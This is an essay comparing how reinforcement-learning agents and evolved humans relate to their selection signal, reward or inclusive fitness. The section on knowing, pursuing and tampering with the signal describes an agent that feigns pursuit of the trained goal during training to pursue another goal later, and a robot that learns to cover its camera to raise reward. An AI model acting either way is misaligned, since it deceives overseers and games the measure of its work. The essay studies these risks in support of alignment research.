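# Agents That Observe Their Selection Signal: Reward in Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Hidden Fitness in Evolution

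## Selection by a score and what the selected agent can perceive

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a numerical score. Natural selection also shapes agents according to a quantity, fitness, which measures how well an organism's genes spread. Forecasts about the goals of trained AI systems often rely on an analogy between the two: natural selection favored fitness, but humans ended up wanting food, sex, company and much else, so a system trained on reward may also end up with goals other than reward. This analogy overlooks a difference in what the agents can perceive. Early humans could not perceive fitness, but in memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, where a network practises on many tasks until it can adapt quickly to a new one, the network receives its reward as an input at every step.

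### Reward, return and the weight update

The standard textbook treatment comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent interacts with an environment, meaning everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent perceives a situation and takes an action, and the environment then produces a new situation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that leads from situations to actions, or to a probability for each possible action. An episode is one bounded run, such as a single game of tic-tac-toe. The return is the reward summed from some step t to the last step T of the episode:

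G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T)

Many systems also discount rewards, so a later reward adds less to the return than the same reward now. The aim is a policy that maximizes expected return.

In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behavior depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights, written θ. After some experience a learning rule changes them slightly:

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

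Here J(θ) is the expected return under the current weights, ∇J(θ) is the direction of change that would raise it fastest (in practice an estimate from recent episodes), and α is a small step size. This weight update makes actions followed by high return more likely. It uses the reward to estimate ∇J, but doesn't require the network itself to receive the reward as input.

Sutton and Barto use tic-tac-toe to show how differently two methods can use one score. An evolutionary method holds a policy fixed, plays many games with it, counts the wins, and uses the count to choose which policy to try next. Whatever happened inside the games drops out, so that every move in a won game shares the credit, and so do moves that the policy would have made in positions that never came up. The alternative is a table with an estimate of the chance of winning from every position, set at 0.5 for positions where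 the game is still open. When the game passes from position s to position s′, the method shifts the earlier estimate a little toward the later one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

This player learns from the course of each game as well as from the result.

### Outer loops and inner loops

Natural selection works much like the method that only counts wins. An organism lives with the genes it has, and the outcome of its life changes how common those genes are in the next generation. The relevant quantity is inclusive fitness, an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through its relatives' offspring.

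An outer loop is a slow process that shapes agents across lifetimes or training runs. The inner loop is the learning that one agent does within its lifetime, while its genes or weights stay fixed. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a gazelle calf struggles to its feet minutes after birth and runs at 20 miles per hour half an hour later. Selection over many generations made that possible, and the calf's own practice then makes its running more efficient. The selection signal is the quantity the outer loop uses to keep, discard or adjust agents. In evolution it is fitness, and in reinforcement learning it is reward.

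For the outer loop the likeness goes down to the equations. Evolutionary game theory describes selection with the replicator equation, in its simplest form

dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

where x is a type's share of the population, f its fitness and f̄ the average fitness. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives a similar equation for a population of learning agents. Policies with an effective reward above the current average spread, the others gradually fade, and a mutation term keeps the population exploring nearby policies. (The effective reward in this theory emerges from the agents' own physical and learning dynamics, whereas evolutionary theories usually set it in advance.) But the replicator equation only describes which types spread. It has no term for what an individual can perceive, so two processes that match at this level may still put their agents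 in very different positions.

### Counted reward and observed reward

A designer can send the same reward number to two places. The counted reward goes to the outer loop, which adds it up to update or select the agent. The observed reward is a copy that goes to the agent's input, along with the camera image or board position.

Standard reinforcement learning needs only the counted reward. Textbook wording tends to obscure this, because the environment is described as sending reward "to the agent", where "the agent" includes the learning rule. In Sutton and Barto's diagram of a complete agent, the reward changes the policy, while the policy's input is a state built from observations and past actions. Elsewhere in the book they allow, for convenience, that the reward might be one component of the observation. The framework therefore lets the policy receive the reward as input but doesn't require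 it. A policy may also be able to infer its reward from ordinary input. In tic-tac-toe, for example, three Xs in a row mean a win whether or not the policy also receives a "1".

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) deliberately gave the reward both to the network and to the procedure that tunes its weights. The network receives the previous step's reward as an input, along with the previous action. (RL² is a closely related algorithm.) Some of their tasks were bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of reward. When they removed the reward input and left the other inputs as before, performance on all the bandit tasks was at chance. The reward was still used to update the weights, but the network could not find out, within a task, which option was more likely to be rewarded.

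The reward the agent receives as input and the reward used to update its weights are normally equal, but they are separate copies. If a fault raised only the input copy, the agent would see a high reward while the weight update used a low one.

Evolution selects animals by their fitness, but Sutton and Barto note that an animal cannot observe its own fitness, so fitness cannot serve as a reward signal for its learning. In lecture slides for their book, they require that an agent be able to measure its success explicitly and frequently during its lifespan. Fitness meets neither requirement, because much of it depends on what descendants and relatives do later, some of it after the animal's death. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) simulates agents that receive a fitness-based reward signal, which no organism has ever had. In one of its reward schemes,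 an agent receives +1 for every newborn and −1 for every agent that dies at each time step, with each event weighted by Hamming similarity, the fraction of positions at which two genomes match.

### Learned objectives and proxies

Animals have proxies for the selection signal. A proxy is something easier to perceive or pursue than the signal, which correlated with it while selection was at work. Sutton and Barto point out that people cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods but can taste them, and selection left humans with a liking for certain tastes, such as sweetness. In an environment where sweet things were mostly ripe fruit, someone who sought sweetness got calories. The liking outlasted the correlation, and it can do harm where confectionery is plentiful.

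A learner with little time, computing power or information can come closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a proxy for it. Sutton and Barto describe computer experiments that show this, in which an outer loop searches for a good reward signal and an inner loop learns from whichever signal it gets. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) uses a similar plan. One model writes a small reward program, such as an arithmetic expression over simple components, and a policy trains on the reward that this program computes. The outer loop then scores the policy by its success rate or accuracy on validation tasks and uses the score to adjust the reward-writing model. Because the policy trains only on the generated reward, the arrangement is in this respect closer to evolution than ordinary reinforcement learning is.

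A learned objective is whatever a trained or evolved agent itself pursues. The best-known treatment of the idea is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls the selection signal the "base objective" and the learned objective the "mesa-objective". It uses "mesa-objective" only for systems that search internally among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by some criterion. Many products of selection don't search this way. Plants, according to the paper, mostly carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand, and a bottle cap holds water in without pursuing anything.

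Their toy example is an agent that learns to solve mazes in which every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores, so the weight update does not favor either goal. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that succeeded in training might therefore go to the doors or to the red objects.

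### Knowing the signal, pursuing it, tampering with it

Discussions of such agents often run three questions together.

- Can the agent know the signal? That is, can its memory or its model of the world hold information about what the outer loop counts?
- Does it pursue the signal, choosing actions for their effect on the quantity counted?
- Will it tamper with the signal, raising a reward by interfering with its computation or delivery instead of doing what the designers set out to measure?

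A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. People who have studied evolutionary biology know the signal that shaped their species, but as Hubinger and colleagues note, humans tend not to care how common their alleles (gene variants) are in the population. For example, someone can understand the theory well and still decide not to have children.

An agent can also pursue the rewarded objective without knowing that it is rewarded. If the maze agent generalizes as intended and walks to the blue doors, it pursues exactly what the reward function rewards, but it may have no information about rewards or training. Hubinger and colleagues call this internalization, because the weight updates have built the objective into the agent. They contrast it with modeling, in which the agent learns to represent the objective as a fact about its situation, perhaps from its input, and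 may keep a different goal.

An agent that models the training objective without sharing it can be hard to tell from one that shares it. The paper illustrates this with a small grid that has two marked corners, A and B. The designers reward reaching A, but the agent wants to reach B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the designers can modify the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, the update makes it seek A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows all this and plans across episodes would behave during training just as a faithful one would. This thought experiment assumes the agent has the relevant knowledge, and it shows only that the behavior would be rational for such an agent.

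An agent can learn to tamper with its reward without knowing about the reward or pursuing it. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward whenever a camera registers a clean floor, and during training its arm happens to knock a cloth over the lens. The reward rises, and the weight update makes that movement more likely. After enough repetitions, the robot routinely covers the camera, even though its network has no representation of cameras or rewards. Sutton and Barto warn more generally that agents can discover unexpected, sometimes dangerous ways to make their environments deliver reward.

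Conversely, an agent may know its reward function, pursue it hard, and have no opportunity to tamper with it. In the book's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto acknowledge that an agent often knows quite a lot about how its rewards are computed, and compare it to a person who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but still cannot solve it. They nevertheless treat the reward computation as outside the agent, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. This separation is a convention of the formalism, and it fails for any real system whose actions can alter the program that calculates the score.

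### Why the difference matters for forecasts

Hubinger and colleagues contrasted machine learning with evolution when discussing how much information an agent would need to carry to share the objective that shaped it. Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected their genetic fitness, so they would have needed an inborn model of both to be aligned with evolution. Machine learning seemed different to them, because a trained system's input may contain information from which it can easily infer how to score well.

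They were comparing evolution with machine learning in general. A reward input like the one Wang and colleagues used is an extreme case of this difference, because the system does not have to infer its score.

How much this weakens the argument from human evolution depends on whether the argument is used as an existence proof or a forecast. Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and said they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. The existence proof holds because selection on one quantity did produce agents that care about other things, whatever the reason. A forecast that trained agents will probably turn out the same way must also assume that the causes of the human outcome are present in training. If one of those causes was that humans could not perceive their fitness, the forecast is weaker for agents that see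 their reward.

Reward is only an imperfect measure of what the designers wanted, and an agent that tracks it closely may keep pursuing it where the two differ. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that if information about the objective enters through the input rather than through weight updates, it may leave the agent's own goals unchanged and so allow the kind of deception in the grid example. They suggested that programmers might want to limit a system's access to such information, but were unsure how far anyone could, because many advanced systems will have to operate where it is readily available.

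## Why ancestral humans could not perceive inclusive fitness

Ancestral humans could not perceive their inclusive fitness because it depends on the difference between what happened and what would have happened if someone had acted differently, added up over several relatives and many years. They could see parts of this, since they watched their children grow up and knew many of their relatives by sight, and they could see signs of other parts.

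### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964 to explain why animals often help relatives at a cost to themselves. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread even if it lowers the carrier's own number of offspring, because the relative may carry a copy and pass it on. The chance that the relative carries a copy depends on relatedness (r), the share of genes that two individuals have in common through recent descent. Among children in the same household, average relatedness is 50% for full siblings, 25% for half-siblings and 0% for stepsiblings (Gaffney et al., 2025).

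Hamilton's rule states when selection favors helping:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses on average, and b is the number the relative gains. Suppose a habit of sharing food leaves the sharer with 0.2 fewer offspring and a sibling with 0.5 more. With a full sibling, rb is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which exceeds 0.2, so the habit spreads. Selection works against the habit with a half-sibling, where rb is 0.125, and with a stepsibling, where rb is zero, even though the meal, the hunger and the gratitude may look the same as with a full sibling.

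Counting family members would also give the wrong answer. For example, suppose a woman has two children, one of whom she could not have raised without her brother's help. Her sister has three children, one of whom survived only because the woman provided food. The woman's inclusive fitness is 1.5, which includes 1 for the child she would have raised without help and 0.5 for the niece or nephew she saved. Her sister's other two children don't count because they would have survived anyway, and the child her brother helped her raise counts toward his inclusive fitness instead of hers.

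### What a sense organ would have to report

Sense organs respond to things that are physically present, such as sugar on the tongue or damage to the skin. Sharing food today may help a nephew reach adulthood twenty years later in another camp. Even a sharer who lived to meet him could not see that he would otherwise have starved. Inclusive fitness depends partly on that difference, but the starvation never happened, so there was nothing to sense.

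A person's fitness also has to be compared with everyone else's, because a type spreads only if its fitness is above the population's average. Raising three surviving children is a success if most people raise two, but not if most raise four. A forager could compare families within the band, but the relevant average is that of the whole breeding population.

Ancestral humans could not perceive inclusive fitness exactly, but perhaps an approximation would have been enough. They could see and count their surviving grandchildren, and that number is a far better guide to fitness than sweetness is. If visibility were all that mattered, selection could have produced people who wanted as many grandchildren as possible and treated food, friendship and comfort as means to that end. Most people do care about their descendants, but they also want many other things and often put those first. So the inability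 to perceive fitness exactly explains only part of why people did not evolve to put grandchildren first. The rest of the explanation is that grandchildren arrive rarely and late, so an individual can learn little from their number and would struggle to work out which earlier choices affected it.

### Cues in place of relatedness

Relatedness is one of the terms in Hamilton's rule, and people cannot see it either. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposes that the brain keeps a kinship index for every familiar person, an internal estimate of how closely that person is related. The index would affect willingness to help that person. It would also affect aversion to sex with them, because children of close relatives tend to be less healthy.

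They tested two cues. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which very reliably marks the baby as a sibling but is available only to older siblings. Younger siblings must rely on the second cue, which is how long two children live together while their parents care for them.

Lieberman and colleagues argue that a child could not learn from experience which cues indicate relatedness, because it would have to check its guesses against the true relatedness of the people around it, which it cannot observe. The cues must therefore be part of the evolved design. Selection could remove bad cues because people who relied on them left fewer copies of their genes.

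More than 600 people, most of them young adults, filled in questionnaires about their families. For the altruism measure, 154 participants described 287 sibling pairs. They reported how many favors they had done the sibling in the past month and rated their willingness to donate a kidney to the sibling from 0 to 6, and the researchers added the two into a score between 0 and 16. Other participants ranked 19 acts, including two of brother-sister incest, by moral wrongness, or reported how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling. The researchers treated the newborn cue as present if the participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same biological mother.

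If the brain uses time spent together only when it lacks the better cue, years of living together should predict the answers only in the group without that cue. The correlations were as follows.

| Measure | Correlation with years together, newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism toward the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Sexual disgust, by ranking | 0.33 | −0.10 |
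| Sexual disgust, by rating (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Altruism was high from the start when the newborn cue was present, with a mean of 8.49, compared with 6.97 when it was absent. Without the cue, altruism rose gradually with time together, and pairs needed roughly 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. Among older siblings, who could have had both cues, the newborn cue still predicted altruism when the researchers controlled for years together, though the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.22. The correlation between years together and altruism fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when they controlled for the newborn cue.

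Participants' beliefs about their siblings' parentage did not predict most of the measures once the researchers controlled for years together. More years in the same home went with more altruism and more sexual aversion even among people who thought that a sibling was adopted or a stepsibling, so believing that someone was not a relative did not cancel the response to the cue. Lieberman and colleagues also review older anthropological work, which similarly found that unrelated children who grew up together, for instance in a communal crèche, later had lower rates of marriage or marital fertility.

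This evidence is all correlational, and the researchers acknowledge that the brain may use some unidentified cue that closely tracks the two they measured. The result for altruism has held up fairly well. *Coresidence duration and cues of maternal investment regulate sibling altruism across cultures* reports six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina that support the role of both cues. Seeing one's father care for the newborn had no effect on altruism, which makes sense if a man's care was a less certain sign of shared parentage than a woman's.

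The evidence on incest is less consistent. Lieberman and colleagues found that total time living together predicted aversion better than the age at which it began, whereas Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found signs of a sensitive period in early childhood, at least for men who had not had the newborn cue. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a smaller study, found an effect of time spent with a same-sex sibling but not with an opposite-sex one, the reverse of the original pattern. The exact list of cues is therefore open, but it is much harder to doubt that people rely on cues of some kind. These cues can produce behavior that looks like the result of a calculation. When respondents in *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* chose which of two inbreeding situations to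 avoid, their choices closely followed the predictions of inclusive fitness theory.

### One life is too small a sample

Suppose a person could see his or her own offspring perfectly and wanted only to have more of them. Could that person learn which habits help? Imagine a habit, such as drying meat for the winter, that raises the mean number of surviving offspring from 2.0 to 2.1. Families vary a great deal by luck, and if the variance is about as large as the mean, a researcher who compared people with and without the habit would need

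n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.0 + 2.1) / 0.1² ≈ 3,200

lives in each group. (The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.) A person has one life, with or without the habit, and gets a single draw from one of the two distributions, near its end.

Selection can act on a difference too small for any individual to notice, because the consequences of thousands of lives accumulate in the gene pool. In the simplest model, each individual carries one copy of a gene and passes it to every child. If a variant of this gene produces the meat-drying habit, its odds against the alternative are multiplied by 2.1/2.0 = 1.05 every generation. For the variant to spread from 1% of the population to 99%, its odds must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. If the advantage lasts, this takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.05 ≈ 188 generations, or a little under 5,000 years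 at 25 years each. The count starts at 1% because most new variants with so small an advantage die out by chance while they are still rare.

The economist Arthur Robson used this contrast to explain human preferences in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001). In his model, an individual chooses repeatedly between two options whose payoffs are unknown at first. Each choice yields some rate of consumption, and consumption leads to offspring at a rate that has been the same for many generations. One type of individual judges the options by the offspring that follow, but it has so few that it sometimes settles on the worse option. Another type has a built-in liking for consumption, scaled to the number of offspring that consumption usually brought a great many earlier individuals. Selection favors this second type because it learns from every meal and so makes fewer mistakes.

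*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) formalizes this argument. It shows that a utility function of this kind, combined with a simple rule of thumb that uses no beliefs about probabilities, adapts quickly to any unknown payoffs and is evolutionarily optimal. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for all possible payoffs must behave as if it contained that utility function.

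Animals can learn well from food. Robson cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two feeding places with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to learn more about the two places, and they came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. They had many trials and found out immediately whether each one yielded food. A great tit could not learn from its chicks in this way, even if it saw them clearly, because chicks don't provide such frequent and immediate feedback.

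Robson's argument against valuing offspring therefore depends on humans having few of them. It would not hold for a creature that reproduced thousands of times in its life and learned of each success immediately.

### Utility for food, sex and status

Selection might favor a taste for food over a wish for descendants because of limited foresight as well as a small sample. Robson compares the problem to chess, where the program Deep Blue could look only a limited number of moves ahead. It therefore scored the positions it reached by the pieces left and their placement, although these matter only as means to winning. A utility function that covers food and sex might similarly help an animal choose between actions when it cannot calculate as far ahead as its grandchildren.

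Two later models make the reason precise. In the first, from *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a piece of food. It succeeds (survives long enough to reproduce, say) with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The agent receives a noisy signal about each probability. The crucial assumption is that it uses the same rule to convert both signals into estimates, which represents the fact that genes cannot supply a separate, correct way of weighing evidence for every situation.

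Success brings the agent a utility of 1 and failure 0. The act of accepting brings an extra utility y, which may be positive, negative or zero. Let δ be the agent's estimate of p minus its estimate of q. The agent then accepts whenever

y + δ > 0

Selection favors the value of y that leads to the most successes. With Δ for the true difference p − q, and assuming that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true difference on average, Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

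E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

When the agent is undecided between accepting and rejecting, the two choices should in fact be equally good on average. A utility over success alone (y = 0) is best if and only if the agent's estimates are right on average in the cases where it thinks the choices are equal. This condition always holds for an agent that interprets its signals flawlessly, but holds only by coincidence for one that misreads them.

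In one of their examples, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent knows it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is pure noise, also uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent takes both signals at face value, it often turns down good food because it overestimates its chances without it. The best correction is a liking for the food itself, set at y = 1/3, which raises the success rate from 50% (at y = 0) to about 52.5%. An agent that knew q would reach 55.6%, so the liking recovers almost half of the success lost to bad information.

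Better beliefs would help even more, but Samuelson and Swinkels explain why selection did not simply supply them. Mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and animals with that preference then do better or worse regardless of the mechanism. It is much harder for mutations to build in knowledge of vitamin A and what it does for the body. Similarly, selection can adjust the strength of sexual desire much more easily than it can produce people born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time.

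So the strength of a desire need not match the importance of its object. Courtship needs no pleasure of its own if the agent enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it. But the urge to blink is nearly impossible to resist for more than a few seconds, because people rarely have reliable information that they would be better off with their eyes open. Utility corrects the agent's errors about the value of an action at the point where the agent hesitates. In the model, utility can even depend on things that have no effect on success. Cashews on the table are harder to resist than cashews in the pantry, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that the sight of food helps identify occasions when the agent's own judgment should get less weight.

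*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012, preliminary draft) divides the information differently. Some facts have stayed the same over evolutionary time, for example that fatty food is a vital source of energy. Others are local, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks. In the model, Nature (a metaphor for long trial and error) knows the stable facts and chooses the individual's utility function, while the individual knows the local facts and chooses an action. Nature cannot tell the individual what it knows, but it can build that knowledge into what the individual likes.

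Fitness itself would be the best utility function for an individual that knew both the local and the stable facts, but if the individual knows only the local facts, fitness alone will generally lead it to the wrong action. The main theorem shows that if its utility is instead fitness plus a term that depends on the action and the stable facts, an individual with only local information chooses exactly as a fully informed one would. The proof assumes that each action has diminishing returns, that a better state of the world raises the return to every action, and that no action lowers the return to another. Rayo and Robson also consider a creature with the right response to every local situation wired in. They think the list of responses would have to be immense, and that an intelligent animal is likely to do better by working out the details for itself.

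In both models, a utility over offspring alone is best for agents that already understand how their actions lead to offspring. The agents' utility can respond to success itself, which is not hidden from them as inclusive fitness was from early humans. Agents without that understanding still do better if they like food, because they can perceive success without knowing what produces it.

The theory is less developed for status. Robson thought it very plausible that the concern with status has a biological origin, but that nobody had yet provided the definitive treatment. Rayo and Robson later extended their model to show how selection could favor people who try to keep up with their neighbors. Vromen (2003) questioned the whole approach in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. He examined Robson's scenarios in detail and objected that they ignore relevant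 ideas from other evolutionary work, which lead to a somewhat different picture of human behavior. The models show what selection would favor under their assumptions, but whether human tastes actually arose this way is a historical question.

### Searching for the best inner reward

Computer simulations can test the same idea with agents that learn. Singh, Lewis and Barto ran the experiments that Sutton and Barto describe, in which an outer loop searches for a good reward signal. They used one function to measure an agent's fitness over its whole life and another to give the reward from which it learns. The outer loop tries many candidate reward functions, including fitness itself, and trains agents with each in a range of environments. It keeps the function whose agents end with the highest average fitness.

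In one simulated world, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness goes up at every step on which it is not hungry, whether or not it is thirsty, but it cannot eat while thirsty. The best reward function found by the search lowered the reward for thirst as well as hunger, and its agents achieved higher fitness than agents rewarded by fitness alone. Agents rewarded by fitness alone had to learn through long trial and error that drinking, which brought no immediate reward, made a later meal possible.

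In another world the food is in boxes, and in one version the boxes stay empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded the agent for opening boxes from the beginning, so that it had the skill by the time the food appeared. A search over many lives could establish that boxes would matter later, but no single agent could have known this early in its life.

These agents gained fitness in small, frequent increments, and a fitness-based reward was available to them. A different reward worked better because they had limited time to learn and limited ability to plan. With a perfect model of the grid and unlimited computation, an agent rewarded only for fitness would drink whenever drinking led to food, and the reward for quenching thirst would add nothing. The economists arrived at the same condition. The simulated worlds are tiny, though, and people designed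 them so that a helpful intermediate goal existed.

### Computation and description length

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why selection of any kind might produce agents that pursue proxies. One is that proxies reduce computation. An agent that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out from scratch that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury serve this end. In their example, a child would avoid stubbing its toe only after realizing that the injury slightly lowered its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this reasoning unnecessary, because evolution, the outer loop, has in effect already done the calculation. Similarly, an agent that values food for its own sake can think about how to get it instead of whether it is worth getting. Mistakes in the long calculation would also reduce fitness, so a creature with good proxies might leave more descendants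 than one that tried to maximize descendants.

Their other argument concerns description length, the amount of information needed to specify an agent. An outer loop that tends to find simple agents will tend to find agents with simple goals, and many simple proxies usually fit the training experience about as well as the true objective does. For early humans, the true objective took an especially long description, because they could not learn about DNA or genetic fitness from their senses and the genome would have had to encode a whole model of both. A goal involving food or pain can have a shorter description because the senses already supply most of what it refers to.

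The kin-detection results suggest a limit to this second argument. If Lieberman and colleagues are right, the genome specifies a fairly elaborate device, with two cues, a rule for combining them and a separate estimate for every familiar person, and none of it requires a concept of genes. Inherited machinery can therefore track one component of fitness quite closely without containing a description of fitness. A wish for surviving grandchildren would also have needed no model of DNA, so description length cannot explain why that wish did not dominate. The amount of computation required, together with the small number of grandchildren anyone can learn from, explains it better.

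Both arguments apply differently to an agent that receives its reward as an input. A goal such as "make this input high" is short to specify because it can refer directly to the input. The computational problem remains, because the agent still has to find out which actions raise the input, and a built-in preference for the usual means of raising it would still save work. Hubinger and colleagues add that this saving depends on a fairly stable link between the proxy and the objective. If the rewarded actions or objects change from one task to the next, a fixed preference for any of them saves little, and the agent has to learn from its rewards which ones to pursue.

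## What happens when fitness becomes known or visible

Humans now know about fitness. Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859, and many schools teach the basics to teenagers. If only ignorance kept people from pursuing fitness, some who know about it should have started by now. Simulations are another case, because a programmer can calculate a simulated creature's fitness and use it as the reward it learns from.

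### What people do with the knowledge

Sperm donation would suit a man who wanted as many descendants as possible very well, because each child carries half of his genes and other people raise it at their own expense. BioNews' *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident* reports that British clinics may also compensate donors with up to £45 per visit.

Few men donate sperm. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the UK's fertility regulator, reports about 400 new sperm donors a year in the early 1990s and about 800 a year in the late 2010s (*Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020*). The UK has more than ten million men between 18 and 45. At 800 a year, about 21,600 donors would register over those 27 years, or roughly 0.2% of these men. The share of British men who donate is even lower, because many donors live abroad. The Independent reported that imports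 made up 52% of newly registered sperm donors in 2020. Clinics also screen applicants, so more men are willing to donate than register. But even if clinics rejected 95% of applicants, only about 4% of men would have volunteered.

Donors don't seem to be motivated by spreading their genes either. More than 2,300 people donated sperm or eggs in 2019, according to HFEA's *Rise of egg and sperm donation ends heartache for thousands*. About 1,500 of them were women donating eggs. Clinics need fewer men because one man can donate many times. Egg donation requires a medical procedure with some risk, which makes it a far worse way to spread genes than sperm donation. The regulator concludes from its own and earlier research that UK donors give largely for altruistic reasons. But donors may not report their motives accurately, and a man who wanted to spread his genes might not want to admit it.

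Donor eggs, sperm or embryos accounted for about 1 in 137 UK births in 2024, according to HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024*. When a couple has a child this way, at least one of the parents has no genetic link to the child. Such parents went to great trouble to have a child who doesn't carry their genes, even though children contribute to a parent's fitness by carrying that parent's genes.

With billions of people in the world, someone probably does want to maximize their fitness. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch man to stop donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children, though the number of children does not establish his motive.

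Most people want children, or at least care a great deal about the ones they have, and this can look like a desire for fitness. The two come apart in unusual cases. If doctors could cure a child's disease only by rewriting most of its genome, few parents would refuse because too little of their own DNA would be left. People also weighed children against other things long before modern contraception. Bugos and McCarthy, who studied the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. (Some of these deaths may have served fitness, since a mother on the move can carry only one small child.)

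### Knowledge that came too late

The human case confirms that an agent can know its selection signal without pursuing it. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that perceived the signal throughout its selection, because humans discovered natural selection only after it had formed their motives.

Selection has had almost no time to act on people's knowledge of it. Suppose a gene variant makes people who have heard of natural selection want to maximize their fitness. Before 1859 the variant would have had no effect, so selection could not have favored it. About seven generations have passed since then. If the variant gave its carriers 5% more surviving children, its odds against the alternative would have grown by a factor of 1.05⁷ ≈ 1.4, taking it from 1% of the population to 1.4%. Even an implausible advantage of 50% would have brought it only to about 15%. So the rarity of fitness maximizers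 today would be unsurprising even if selection strongly favored them.

Also, by the time teenagers learn what inclusive fitness is, they already have friends, tastes and ambitions, and they get no reward from the biology lesson for changing any of these.

People can understand how an act affects their fitness without perceiving the effect. A British sperm donor may know that donation raises his fitness, but he feels nothing when a child is born in another city. The first sign of success he notices may be a message from the child, who can contact him after turning 18. By contrast, a network that receives its reward as an input gets the number at the next time step.

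Contraception may have changed what selection favors. When sex usually led to pregnancy, a desire for sex was enough to produce children. Now that people can have sex without conceiving, family size should depend more on how much they want children. If that wish is partly heritable, selection should strengthen it. The effect could still be small, because culture and income also influence family size and can change within a generation. The wish for children would also be another proxy for fitness. A couple who want to raise three children at home have no particular reason to want to donate eggs or sperm, even though donating could give them more genetic offspring.

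### Would visible fitness have changed the outcome?

If our ancestors had been born with a visible gauge of their inclusive fitness, it could have worked in two ways. A slow gauge would move only when a birth or death changed the total. A fast gauge would display expected fitness, so it would rise a little after a good meal and fall after a snakebite. Nothing in nature could have supplied the fast gauge's readings, which would require a forecast of the agent's whole future and its relatives' futures. But distinguishing the two gauges helps to separate arguments that otherwise sound alike.

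Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes agents who care purely about inclusive fitness. They have sex only to reproduce, and they eat because they have reasoned that reproduction requires food. Yudkowsky's first reason why selection did not build such agents is that it is hard to build a powerful enough consequentialist, an agent that chooses actions by working out their results. The slow gauge would not have removed this difficulty, because an agent with the gauge would still have had to work out that eating today would move it in twenty years.

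In a related objection, a commenter on Kaj Sotala's post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* points out that a dragonfly could not maximize its fitness explicitly, because its brain is too small to understand what fitness is. A bigger brain would need space and energy that a dragonfly cannot spare, so the dragonfly is fitter as it is. The commenter thinks something similar holds for humans. This is a good argument against explicit reasoning about genes, even where the facts are available. It is weaker against an agent with the fast gauge, which could do well without any concept of a gene, by repeating whatever it did before the gauge rose.

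Sotala argues that fitness was never the target of selection. Selection acts on particular traits in a particular environment, and fitness measures how strongly it favors them. Suppose a breeder who likes light-colored moths starts with 100 of them, carrying 120 copies of a "light" gene variant and 80 of a "dark" one. The breeder lets all the light moths breed but only some of the darker ones, and the next generation has 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The light variant's fitness was 45 (5,400 divided by 120) and the dark variant's was 32.5, but the breeder's goal was lightness, not fitness. In the wild, the favored trait can change with the environment. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened the cities, and light moths recovered when the air got cleaner.

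On this view, humans still have the desires that selection gave them, including a desire for children, and weigh them against each other as people always have. They did not fail to learn an objective called fitness. One could reply that the criterion for success stayed constant while the moths changed color, because each color spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, just as a Go player can change tactics while still trying to win.

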